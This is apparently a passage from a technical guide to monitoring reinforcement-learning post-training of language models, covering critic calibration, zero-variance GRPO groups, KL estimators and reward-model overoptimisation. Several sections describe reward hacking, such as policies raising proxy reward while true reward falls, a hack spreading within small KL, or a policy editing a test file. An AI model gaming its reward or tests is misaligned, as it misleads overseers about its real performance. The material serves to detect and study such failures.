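| 4 | 1.4 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

The update makes the last two tokens of a correct answer less likely. With rewards of 0 or 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the advantage in a correct answer is $1 - V$, so only a value prediction above 1 can cause this. Similarly, a prediction of −0.2 in a wrong answer gives an advantage of +0.2, and the update reinforces a failure. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a negative advantage in a correct answer may be legitimate, because the answer can contain a bad step that later steps corrected.

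The last column shows why bootstrapping makes the problem harder to correct. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is 1 for every token, which pulls the predictions of 1.3 and 1.4 back down. At $\lambda = 0.95$, three of the four targets slightly exceed 1, so the critic trains towards impossible values. The excess would be larger at $\lambda = 0$, where the targets would be 0.9, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.

The best evidence that out-of-range values do harm comes from Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward close to 1. PPO collapsed even at $\lambda = 1$. A variant that limits the change in each token's probability, instead of the ratio, was stable at $\lambda = 1$ and unstable at 0.99. In the unstable setting, the critic predicted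 values outside [0, 1]. Qi and colleagues then replaced its output $z$ with

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right),$$

which can't leave the reward range. The extreme values disappeared and the training reward approached 1.

The bound also changes the critic's gradients, so the experiment doesn't prove that the impossible values alone caused the trouble. The unbounded critic trained stably at $\lambda = 1$, so its errors seem most harmful when combined with bootstrapping. On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered the score on a held-out mathematics competition, a milder effect than in the small test.

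The range check has a sound mathematical basis and some experimental support as a sign of a faulty critic, but it has no track record as a predictor of collapse. A search found no study of its lead time or false-alarm rate.

### What to log, and what hides the problem

NVIDIA's trainer logs the minimum, maximum and mean value prediction. The minimum and maximum are too noisy to use alone, because a batch of 512 rollouts with 4,000 tokens each contains about two million predictions, and one odd token can set the maximum. The share of predictions outside the possible range is steadier. Small overshoots are normal on easy prompts, where the true value may be 0.98 and the critic's error 0.05, so it helps to also log the share of predictions that fall outside the range by more than some margin.

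The engineer should split both shares by position in the response, for example into tenths, because an overall figure of 1 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of the values in the final tenth are impossible. Splitting them again by outcome shows the direction of the error's effect. Predictions above the ceiling penalise correct answers, but only make the penalty too large for wrong ones.

Several common safeguards hide this warning sign. Clamping replaces any prediction above 1 with 1, which turns the advantages of −0.3 and −0.4 in the example into 0. This is less harmful, but a log of clamped values will never show a violation, so the trainer should record the raw output before clamping. A bounded head, such as one that uses the arctangent, can't produce an impossible value. The closest substitute is to track saturation, the share of predictions very close to 0 or 1, and how often the outcome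 contradicts those predictions. The same applies to the categorical head in *Start Classifying* (2026), which spreads probability over a fixed set of reward levels and so can't predict a value above the highest one.

In NVIDIA's recipe, value clipping stops the loss from falling further once a prediction has moved 0.2 from its old value, but it doesn't confine predictions to a fixed range. If the old prediction was 1.4 and the target is 1, the critic gets no further correction from that batch once its prediction reaches 1.2.

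Batch normalisation subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation, which can hide impossible predictions. If the four tokens above made up a whole batch, their advantages at $\lambda = 1$ would become +1.41, +0.47, −0.78 and −1.09, and you couldn't tell from these figures that a prediction was impossible. Normalisation can also correct some of the critic's error. If the critic is 0.5 too high everywhere and $\lambda$ is 1, subtracting the mean removes the error completely, and the run may train normally with a large share of its values out of range.

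But normalisation can corrupt good advantages too. Qi and colleagues point out that it turns a small positive advantage negative if the advantage is below the batch mean. They also found that normalised advantages grew during training while the raw ones stayed small. As the policy approaches its best performance, the true advantages shrink, and dividing by an ever smaller standard deviation scales the remaining noise up to full size. The trainer should therefore log the raw advantages, the normalised ones, and the share whose sign normalisation flips.

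### What a critic inside the range can still get wrong

A critic that predicts 0.5 for every token of every response passes the range check, even though its predictions don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. At $\lambda = 1$, every token of a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.5. The only nonzero temporal-difference error is at the last token, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ a token 100 places earlier receives 0.6 per cent of it.

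Explained variance catches this critic. It compares the predictions with the outcomes:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, a constant scores 0, and a critic worse than a constant scores below 0. A fixed offset doesn't change the variance, so a critic that is always 0.5 too high would also score 1. It would fail the range check at once, which is a good reason to log both the score and the range check.

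Explained variance depends heavily on the target it is measured against. Qi and colleagues measured it against the bootstrapped target at $\lambda = 0.99$ and saw it climb quickly towards 1 while training remained unstable. The target consisted largely of the critic's own old predictions, which are easy to predict. NVIDIA's trainer computes the metric against the returns it trains the critic on, and its example configuration sets $\lambda$ to 0.95 for both critic and policy, so an engineer who copies it will get a value that makes the critic look better than it is. Engineers can avoid this by computing the metric against the final reward, or by giving the critic its own $\lambda$ of 1, which NVIDIA's software supports.

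Even a perfect critic's explained variance is below 1 when measured against real outcomes, because the critic can't predict chance. If the policy solves half the prompts 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, the highest possible explained variance at the first token is 0.64. This maximum falls towards 0 as the policy improves and all prompts become equally easy. Explained variance can therefore decline slowly in a successful run, but a sudden drop or a negative value is harder to explain this way.

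Checking a critic's calibration by position shows where in the response its predictions go wrong. The engineer groups tokens by position and predicted value, then compares each group's mean prediction with the mean final reward of the rollouts its tokens came from. Among early tokens with a predicted value near 0.8, about 80 per cent should belong to successful rollouts. All tokens in a rollout share one outcome, so the effective sample size is the number of rollouts, not the number of tokens.

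This comparison should include rollouts cut off at the length limit. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports PPO runs with a 9-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Reward collapsed repeatedly when both the policy and the critic were trained on every rollout. When the team excluded truncated rollouts from both, reward among completed responses improved, but the share of truncated responses approached 100 per cent and overall reward stayed low. One plausible reason is that the critic was no longer trained on responses that failed for being too long. Excluding truncated rollouts only from the policy's updates worked better, although reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

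A critic can also tell good responses from bad ones without identifying which tokens made the difference. Testing for this requires *Monte Carlo values*, which estimate the true value of a partial response by sampling many continuations from it and taking the share that succeed. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, computed these values for a 4-billion-parameter model and found that they often changed sharply between neighbouring points in a response while the critic's predictions barely moved. During training, the critic got better at separating successful from failed responses but worse at tracking changes in value within them. Explained variance could therefore rise while the advantages lose token-level detail.

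Part of the explanation lies in the critic's loss. With the same final reward as the target at every token, the mean squared error over a response of length $T$ splits into two terms,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ their mean. The second term penalises any variation within the response. With unlimited data and capacity, the true values would still minimise the loss, so this is a pull towards flatness and doesn't make it inevitable. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three widely spaced tokens per response, its squared error against the Monte Carlo values fell by 36 per cent at 30 per cent of the way through a response, by 11 per cent at 60 and by 21 per cent at 90.

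*TPPO* (2026) reports an even starker result. Between neighbouring points in a response, the critic's prediction and the Monte Carlo value moved in the same direction 50.34 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91 per cent at the last, no better than chance. Noise probably accounts for some of this. When the true value barely changes, Monte Carlo estimates move at random, so even a perfect critic would agree with them only half the time.

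The test takes a lot of compute, but it is practical at occasional checkpoints. Sampling 16 continuations from each of five positions in 50 responses requires 4,000 partial rollouts. With 16 continuations, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, so the test will reveal only large changes within a response.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to train two critics and watch where they disagree. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (AsyPPO), used two small critics to guide a larger policy. Critics that started from the same pretrained checkpoint and saw the same data made almost identical predictions, so their agreement was uninformative. The researchers therefore split the responses to each prompt between the two critics to make them differ. AsyPPO averages their predictions to compute advantages. It ignores the advantages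 of the 20 per cent of tokens on which the critics agree most, and excludes the 20 per cent on which they disagree most from a bonus that encourages varied output. In one test that reused each batch four times, ignoring the advantages of the high-agreement tokens raised accuracy by about six points.

Liu and colleagues used disagreement between critics to adjust the updates, not to warn of a failing run. They interpret strong agreement as a sign that a token offers little further learning signal. Agreement doesn't show that the critics are accurate, since two critics that both predict 0.5 everywhere agree completely. A rise in disagreement may well show that the policy is producing text unlike what the critics were trained on, but the experiments don't test that.

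### A collapse that begins in the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a critic causing a run to collapse. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, with rewards of +1 and −1. They set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and started the critic from a reward model, both common practices. Scores on held-out problems began to fall as soon as training started, and the responses became much shorter.

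Yuan and colleagues trace the first problem to starting the critic from a reward model's weights. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give low scores to unfinished ones. As a critic, it therefore predicts low values early in a response and higher ones later. Most one-step errors are then positive before the policy has learned anything, and the advantages of early tokens are too high. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted advantages against token position, and argue that it drives the policy towards short responses. A range check could easily miss the fault, since values that climb from −0.8 to 0.2 are all possible when rewards run from −1 to +1.

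The second problem is that earlier tokens receive less of the final reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 100 places from the end receives 0.6 per cent of it, and one 1,000 places from the end receives practically nothing. The critic's targets for early tokens then consist almost entirely of its own predictions, with no real outcome to correct them.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, has a remedy for each. It first trains only the critic, using responses from the frozen starting policy and $\lambda = 1$. During the run, it keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and uses a lower value for the policy. With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, the share of AIME competition problems solved in a single attempt was as follows.

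| Method | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

The paper's introduction gives a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the higher figure apparently comes from runs with a 16,000-token limit. Under matching conditions, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9, which is still very large.

The evidence for the two causes differs more in strength than the table suggests. Three of the four benchmark scores in the row without separate $\lambda$ are identical to those of a run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic. If the two rows describe the same run, this comparison shows that the policy benefits from a lower $\lambda$, but it doesn't test what happens when the critic's targets fade. The table also has no row without the critic's pretraining, although the collapse in response length no longer occurred after pretraining.

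The length of the pretraining mattered. Checkpoints from 50, 100 and 150 steps led to AIME scores of 20.6, 30.1 and 25.1 in a shorter comparison. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the predictions settling into the right range and the slow phase as the critic learning which tokens help, and they credit the slow phase with much of the benefit. A team that ends the critic's warm-up as soon as the values are in range would stop too early. (They also say to continue until both the loss and the explained variance are low. The second must be a slip, since a good critic has a high explained variance.)

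This failure was visible before the policy changed. Plotting mean value and mean advantage by token position on the first batch takes minutes, and a strong slope in the advantages is a reason to train the critic further before starting to update the policy.

Later methods have kept both remedies. VAPO, also from 2025, combines them with a policy $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $\ell$, given by $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha \ell)$. The last one-step error then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, regardless of the response's length. Qi and colleagues got their best compromise between speed and held-out accuracy at $\alpha = 0.4$, where the weight is 8 per cent. NVIDIA's example of the method uses $\alpha = 0.05$, where the weight is about two billionths. With that setting, the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the critic, so its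 calibration by position matters more.

### Groups without signal

In runs without a critic, the main thing to check is the share of zero-variance groups, where every rollout gets the same reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, this share is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate and $G$ is the number of rollouts per group. With a success rate of 0.9 and eight rollouts per group, the share is 43 per cent, so about 55 groups in a batch of 128 would contribute nothing to the gradient.

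It is better to count these groups than to estimate their share from the average success rate, because any spread in success rates between prompts makes the true share higher than the estimate. If the policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.8 per cent, but every group has zero variance.

The count should separate groups in which every rollout passes from groups in which every rollout fails. In a healthy run, the all-pass share rises because the policy has mastered the easy prompts. Someone should check a few of those rollouts for hacks before switching to harder prompts. A rising all-fail share is more worrying. Prompts that used to give mixed results and now always fail suggest a damaged policy or a broken grader. If the share jumps in only one environment, the grader is the first thing to check.

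Fractional rewards need a different measurement, because exact ties become rare. In a group with seven rewards of 1.00 and one of 0.99, the mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so GRPO gives the seven an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth −2.65. Seven rewards of 1 and one of 0 produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. If a language model assigns the rewards, a difference of 0.01 may be only noise in its scoring, yet GRPO pushes the policy away from the eighth response as strongly as if that response had failed completely.

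A group whose rewards differ only because of grader noise isn't included in the usual count of zero-variance groups. The trainer should therefore also log the spread of the raw rewards within each group and the share of groups in which that spread is smaller than the grader's noise. Scoring the same rollouts twice gives an estimate of that noise.

### A run that died with a loss of zero

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, recorded what happens when the learning signal disappears altogether. Their model answers open-ended research questions. A judge model checks each answer against a rubric of about ten requirements, and the reward is the share it meets. After each stage of roughly 70 GRPO steps, the trained model writes the rubrics for the next stage. The researchers kept this loop going for five stages with a 30-billion-parameter model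 to see when it would break.

| Stage | Share of rewards at 0 or at least 0.99 | Mean training reward | Score on agent benchmarks | KL loss at end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 0.086 |
| 4 | 0.249 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.767 | 0.19 | not measurable | 0.055 |

In stage 4, the training reward was the highest yet, while the benchmark score fell by more than half. The final breakdown came at step 20 of stage 5, when one very large update moved the policy far from its starting point. From step 21, the policy loss was exactly 0 and the gradient norm was about 0.003, down from about 0.15. The run continued to step 70, but the policy learned nothing about its task in those steps.

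The KL loss fell from 0.74 to 0.055, which made this look like a recovery. It fell because the KL penalty was the only term still changing the weights, and it pulled the policy back towards the reference. A loss of 0 isn't a warning sign either, since GRPO's loss is often 0 in a healthy run. The tiny gradient was the real evidence of a problem, and counting the groups without signal would have revealed its cause.

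Mei and colleagues say that all four rollouts in each group had become nearly identical, but their other evidence doesn't fit this well. The policy's entropy at the end of stage 5 was 1.27, about the same as at the end of the successful third stage, and they describe severely corrupted text with random tokens. Equal rewards remove the signal even when the rollouts differ, and four different pieces of nonsense can all score 0. A count of zero-variance groups would detect the problem in either case. Their training indicators don't include this count, so we can't tell whether it rose before step 20 or only after the breakdown.

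They also recommend tracking a related warning sign, the share of extreme rewards, shown in the table's second column. With a rubric of ten requirements, most answers should earn partial credit, so a shift towards full or no credit suggests that the rubric no longer separates good answers from bad. They recommend stopping if the share exceeds both 0.15 and twice its value in the previous stage. This condition is met at stage 3, one stage before the benchmark score collapses.

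One stage is a useful lead time, but the rule is weaker than its authors claim. It would not fire for the 14-billion-parameter model, although they say it does so correctly. By their own figures, the share there rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, well short of 0.15. The rule also would not fire at stage 4 of the larger run, where 0.249 is less than twice 0.195. Anyone who ignored the first alarm would have received no second one until the run could no longer be saved. Finally, the rule makes no sense for rewards that are always 0 or 1, because all of them are extreme.

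### Filtering groups and dropping the division

Two changes to GRPO address these problems. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits the first, *dynamic sampling*, to a method called DAPO. The sampler generates more groups than the batch needs and discards those whose rewards don't vary, continuing until the batch is full, so every group in the update carries some signal.

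The sampler has to generate extra groups to replace those with no variance. If 43 per cent of groups have no variance, it has to produce about 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. At a success rate of 99 per cent and eight rollouts per group, it has to produce 13. A limit on attempts keeps a saturated or broken run from generating endlessly.

Dynamic sampling also distorts the logs. It removes zero-variance groups, so their share of the batch is always 0. The trainer has to count them before the filter, and the signal to watch becomes the number of groups generated per group kept. The filter also changes the mean reward. If the policy solves every prompt 90 per cent of the time, the mean among the groups that survive is only about 0.82, so switching the filter on mid-run lowers the reward curve even if the policy hasn't changed. The filter still keeps a group with seven rewards of 1.00 and one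 of 0.99, because its rewards differ.

The second change, from Dr. GRPO, handles that group by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so $A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$. The reward of 0.99 now gets an advantage of −0.009, while a reward of 0 among seven 1s gets −0.875, so the size of the advantage is proportional to the difference in reward.

This also reduces the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes. A single success among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of 0.94 instead of 3.9, while a success in an evenly split group gets 0.5 instead of 1. The formula doesn't distinguish rare honest successes, which are especially valuable, from rare hacks, which are especially dangerous. Smaller advantages don't necessarily lead to smaller steps, because Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If all gradients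 shrink by the same factor, the steps gradually return to their former size.

Neither change would have restored the training signal in the fifth stage of Mei and colleagues' run. Subtracting the mean from four equal rewards gives 0 with or without the division, and dynamic sampling would have kept drawing samples to find mixed groups, which the policy rarely produced by then.

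## Measuring how far the policy has moved: KL monitoring

The advantages set the direction of each update, and KL divergence measures how far the updates have moved the policy. At a single token position it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $a$ in the vocabulary. This is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, taken over the tokens the policy would choose. It is 0 when the models agree, it has no upper limit, and swapping the two models changes the value.

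### Drift over the run and the size of one step

KL to the reference policy measures drift over the whole run, while KL between successive policies measures the size of a single update. Monitoring needs both, because a policy can drift a long way in small steps.

For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. If 100 updates of 0.00001 nats each all push the policy in the same direction, their distances add up, and the KL to the starting policy is $(100 \times \sqrt{0.00001})^2 = 0.1$ nats. If their directions are random, it is only about 0.001 nats. Comparing the KL per update with the KL to the starting policy therefore shows whether the policy is moving steadily in one direction or changing direction at random. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a KL penalty, KL to the starting policy grew roughly with the square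 of the number of steps, as it would if the policy moved steadily in one direction.

| Reading | KL to reference | KL between successive policies |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | One very large update, a new mix of prompts, or the wrong reference weights after a restart | A few extreme advantages, a higher learning rate, or too many updates on one batch |
| Steady climb | Ordinary learning, or a hack that is spreading | Growing updates, an early form of instability |
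| Fall | A reference reset, or a penalty that outweighs a vanishing learning signal | A lower learning rate, or more zero-variance groups |

KL to reference and step size are most useful when read together. A policy can't jump away from its reference without taking a large step, so if KL to reference jumps while the step size stays normal, the engineer should suspect the measurement first. A fall in KL is easy to misread as recovery. In Mei and colleagues' rubric-reward run, KL fell after the policy had collapsed.

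Many trainers compute the step size from the importance ratios during the update. If each batch gets only one update, every ratio is still 1 at that point, so the logged value is 0 however much the update changes the policy. To measure the change, the trainer has to score some of the batch again after the update. If every token's ratio were at the usual clipping limit of 1.2, the KL would be about 0.018 nats per token. A mean near that figure is a sign of very large updates or of a few tokens whose ratios are far beyond that limit.

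### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

The exact sum needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Trainers usually keep only the probabilities of the tokens the policy actually sampled and estimate the KL from those. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi(a)$ for a sampled token $a$, they are

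$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the true KL is 0.226 nats.

| | Token A | Token B | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Reference's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| $k_1$ | +0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 |
| $k_2$ | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 |
| $k_3$ | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 |

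Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL. A single $k_1$ sample is negative whenever the policy samples a token to which it assigns lower probability than the reference does, so a small batch can have a negative mean without any bug. Adding $r - 1$ to $k_1$ gives $k_3$, which is never negative and has the same average because $r - 1$ averages to zero.

Bias makes $k_2$ 25 per cent too low here. In one of Schulman's examples, with two normal distributions and a true KL of 0.5, it is 25 per cent too high, so no fixed correction works. The bias hardly matters when the distributions are close. At a true KL of 0.005 it was 0.2 per cent, while the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. Getting the standard error down to 10 per cent of the true KL in that case would take about 40,000 independent samples with $k_1$ and about 200 with $k_3$.

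$k_3$ can be much less reliable than $k_1$ when the policy has almost eliminated a token that is still likely under the reference, although Schulman concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the reference gives each 0.5. The true KL is 0.685 nats, but $k_3$ is 0.19 for the common token and 493 for the rare one. In 300 samples, there is about a 74 per cent chance that the rare token never appears. $k_3$ then averages 0.19, less than a third of the true value, while $k_1$ averages 0.692, which is close to it. The standard deviation of $k_3$ in this example is about 70 times that of $k_1$.

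Logging both estimators provides a check, because $k_3 - k_1 = r - 1$, and the mean of $r$ should be close to 1. If the two curves stay apart, either the batch is missing rare tokens that contribute much of the KL, or the tokens didn't come from the policy that the trainer is scoring. The documentation of PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library warns that $k_3$ doesn't estimate either direction of the KL on tokens from any other source. This mismatch occurs when rollouts are stale or when the sampler and trainer differ, and the sampler-trainer difference needs to be measured separately.

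*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its exact average where possible. For language models, the estimator computes the full sum over the vocabulary at each position in a sampled response. In the two-token example, every position would then give exactly 0.226. This requires handling two complete distributions per position, which is reasonable for a few hundred rollouts at a checkpoint.

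### Per-token means and per-response totals

The KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses is the sum of the KL at every position in a response, averaged over responses. Many trainers log the mean per token instead. A mean of 0.005 nats over 2,000 tokens is a total of 10 nats.

Total KL per response and mean KL per token can move in opposite directions. If responses grow from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens while the total rises from 10 to 12 nats, the mean falls from 0.005 to 0.003 nats per token. Someone watching only the mean would conclude that the policy had moved closer to the reference, when it had moved further away. The trainer should log both numbers and the response length.

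A mean also does not show how the change is distributed across tokens. A total of 10 nats may come from 0.005 nats at each of 2,000 positions, which a general shift in style might produce, or from 5 nats at each of two positions, which probably means the policy has changed a decision, such as whether to edit a test file. It helps to log the 99.9th percentile of the per-token values, the share of the total from the top 1 per cent of tokens, and the text around the largest values.

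### A good estimate can give a wrong gradient

When KL is a penalty as well as a measurement, an estimator can be right on average and still move the policy in the wrong direction. The weights affect the expected KL by changing each token's log-ratio and by changing which tokens the policy samples. If a trainer adds the estimate to the loss, the gradient includes only the first effect, because automatic differentiation can't pass through sampling, and if it subtracts the estimate from the reward, the gradient includes only the second.

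Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the gradients for $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places and tested all four combinations. In the two-token example, the policy gives token A more probability than the reference does, so a correct penalty should lower A's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. The true gradient of the KL with respect to that logit is +0.161, which lowers the logit because the optimiser moves against the gradient.

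| Penalty | Average gradient | Effect in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | +0.161 | Correct pull towards the reference | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | No pull, only noise | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −0.139 | Push away from the reference | Collapse |
| $k_3$ in the loss | +0.300 | Pull towards the reference, with the wrong strength | Stable |

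With $k_3$ in the reward, the policy pays 1.61 for choosing token B and only 0.07 for choosing A. It learns to avoid B even more, although the reference would choose B more often. Shah and colleagues left out $k_2$. In this example, putting $k_2$ in the loss gives +0.161, so the one estimator with the wrong average has the right gradient. (In a longer response it would miss the effect of each token on later ones.)

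The tests used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with four penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at three of the four. The $k_3$ loss that GRPO made popular was stable, but $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

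Not every run needs a KL penalty to stay stable. In Shah and colleagues' synchronous tests, larger coefficients lowered performance, and on a code-reasoning task the run without a penalty did best. But when the trainer used rollouts from policies 5 to 20 updates old, runs without a penalty became unstable, while $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss kept training stable.

If KL climbs as though there were no penalty, the estimator's placement is worth checking before anyone raises the coefficient. Mei and colleagues' published formula puts the mean of $k_1$ in the loss, which should barely constrain the policy. Their KL still fell as if the penalty worked, so their code may differ from the formula.

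### The overoptimisation curve

The classic evidence linking KL to reward hacking comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments of 2022. Human judgements of true quality were too expensive to collect at every point, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of the human. Its preferences trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers optimised policies against those proxies. They could then plot the true reward, by this definition, against the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the starting policy. True reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

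$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). Gao and colleagues caution that the formula probably fails close to $d = 0$.

Under this formula, true reward peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Stopping at half the KL of the peak loses only 5 per cent of the maximum gain, and stopping at twice that KL loses 8 per cent. At four times the KL the loss is 39 per cent, and at about 7.4 times the whole gain is gone. A KL budget can therefore be approximate, but it has to be the right order of magnitude.

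That is hard to guarantee, because the peak is sensitive to the two constants. It is at 55 nats if $\alpha/\beta$ is 3 and at 99 if the ratio is 3.3. Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the true reward. Policy size made little difference, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty didn't change how much true reward the policy had at a given KL. It acted like stopping early, though the researchers suspect this depends on their settings.

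Later work has confirmed the shape of the curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. When win rates judged by GPT-4 were used as the true reward, Gao and colleagues' formula fit them with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A correction for response length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

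Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They proved that, as n grows, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, at a peak or a low point. The proof relies on properties of best-of-n selection that a trained policy may not have.

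The most recent test explains part of the variation in the peak. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. The best achievable gain in true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. In their theory, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data would add only about 6 nats. Their experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

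None of these three later studies ran policy-gradient training, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that KL doesn't compare well across methods, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. The curve's shape is well supported for learned reward models, but KL alone doesn't show whether a run has passed its peak, so a team has to measure true reward during the run to find out.

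### How a hack fits inside a small KL

A small KL can limit how much the average reward rises. Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy with a KL of $K$ nats per response from the reference can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is one standard deviation at half a nat. This limit applies to both real improvements and reward hacking, so it does little to distinguish them.

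The minimum cost of a hack is easy to calculate. If the reference produces it with probability $q$ and the policy with probability $h$, the KL per response must be at least

$$h \log\frac{h}{q} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-q}.$$

In Prime Intellect's experiment, the share of responses containing the word "Tuesday" rose from roughly 0.16 to 50 per cent. A rise of that size requires a KL of only 2.5 nats per response, or 0.0013 nats per token in a 2,000-token response, which could easily go unnoticed amid the drift of ordinary learning. Real training will usually produce more KL than this minimum, but the KL does not distinguish this change from an equally large improvement. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that very small, well-targeted changes can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL.

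Reward models with unbounded scores carry a further risk. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares two kinds of error in the proxy reward. If the error is light-tailed (huge errors are extremely rare), the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is no better than the starting model's.

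For example, suppose the reference model has probability $1/t^3$ of producing a response that the proxy reward overrates by more than $t$ points. A policy makes these responses more common without changing the relative probabilities of the others.

| Overrated by more than | Share under the reference | Share under the policy | Added proxy reward, at least | KL per response | Chi-squared divergence |
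|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 10 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 100 | 0.22 | $10^8$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.03 | $10^{12}$ |

The false reward grows tenfold from row to row while the KL shrinks. KL depends only on the logarithm of how much more common a response becomes, and a heavy-tailed error grows much faster than that logarithm. If the probability fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same rewards would require a KL of about 10, 100 and 1,000 nats.

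Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They present heavy-tailed error as a danger for future reward sources. The failure they describe can't occur when rewards run from 0 to 1, as they do with most checkers and unit tests, but a rare hack can still take over the policy with only a small increase in KL divergence.

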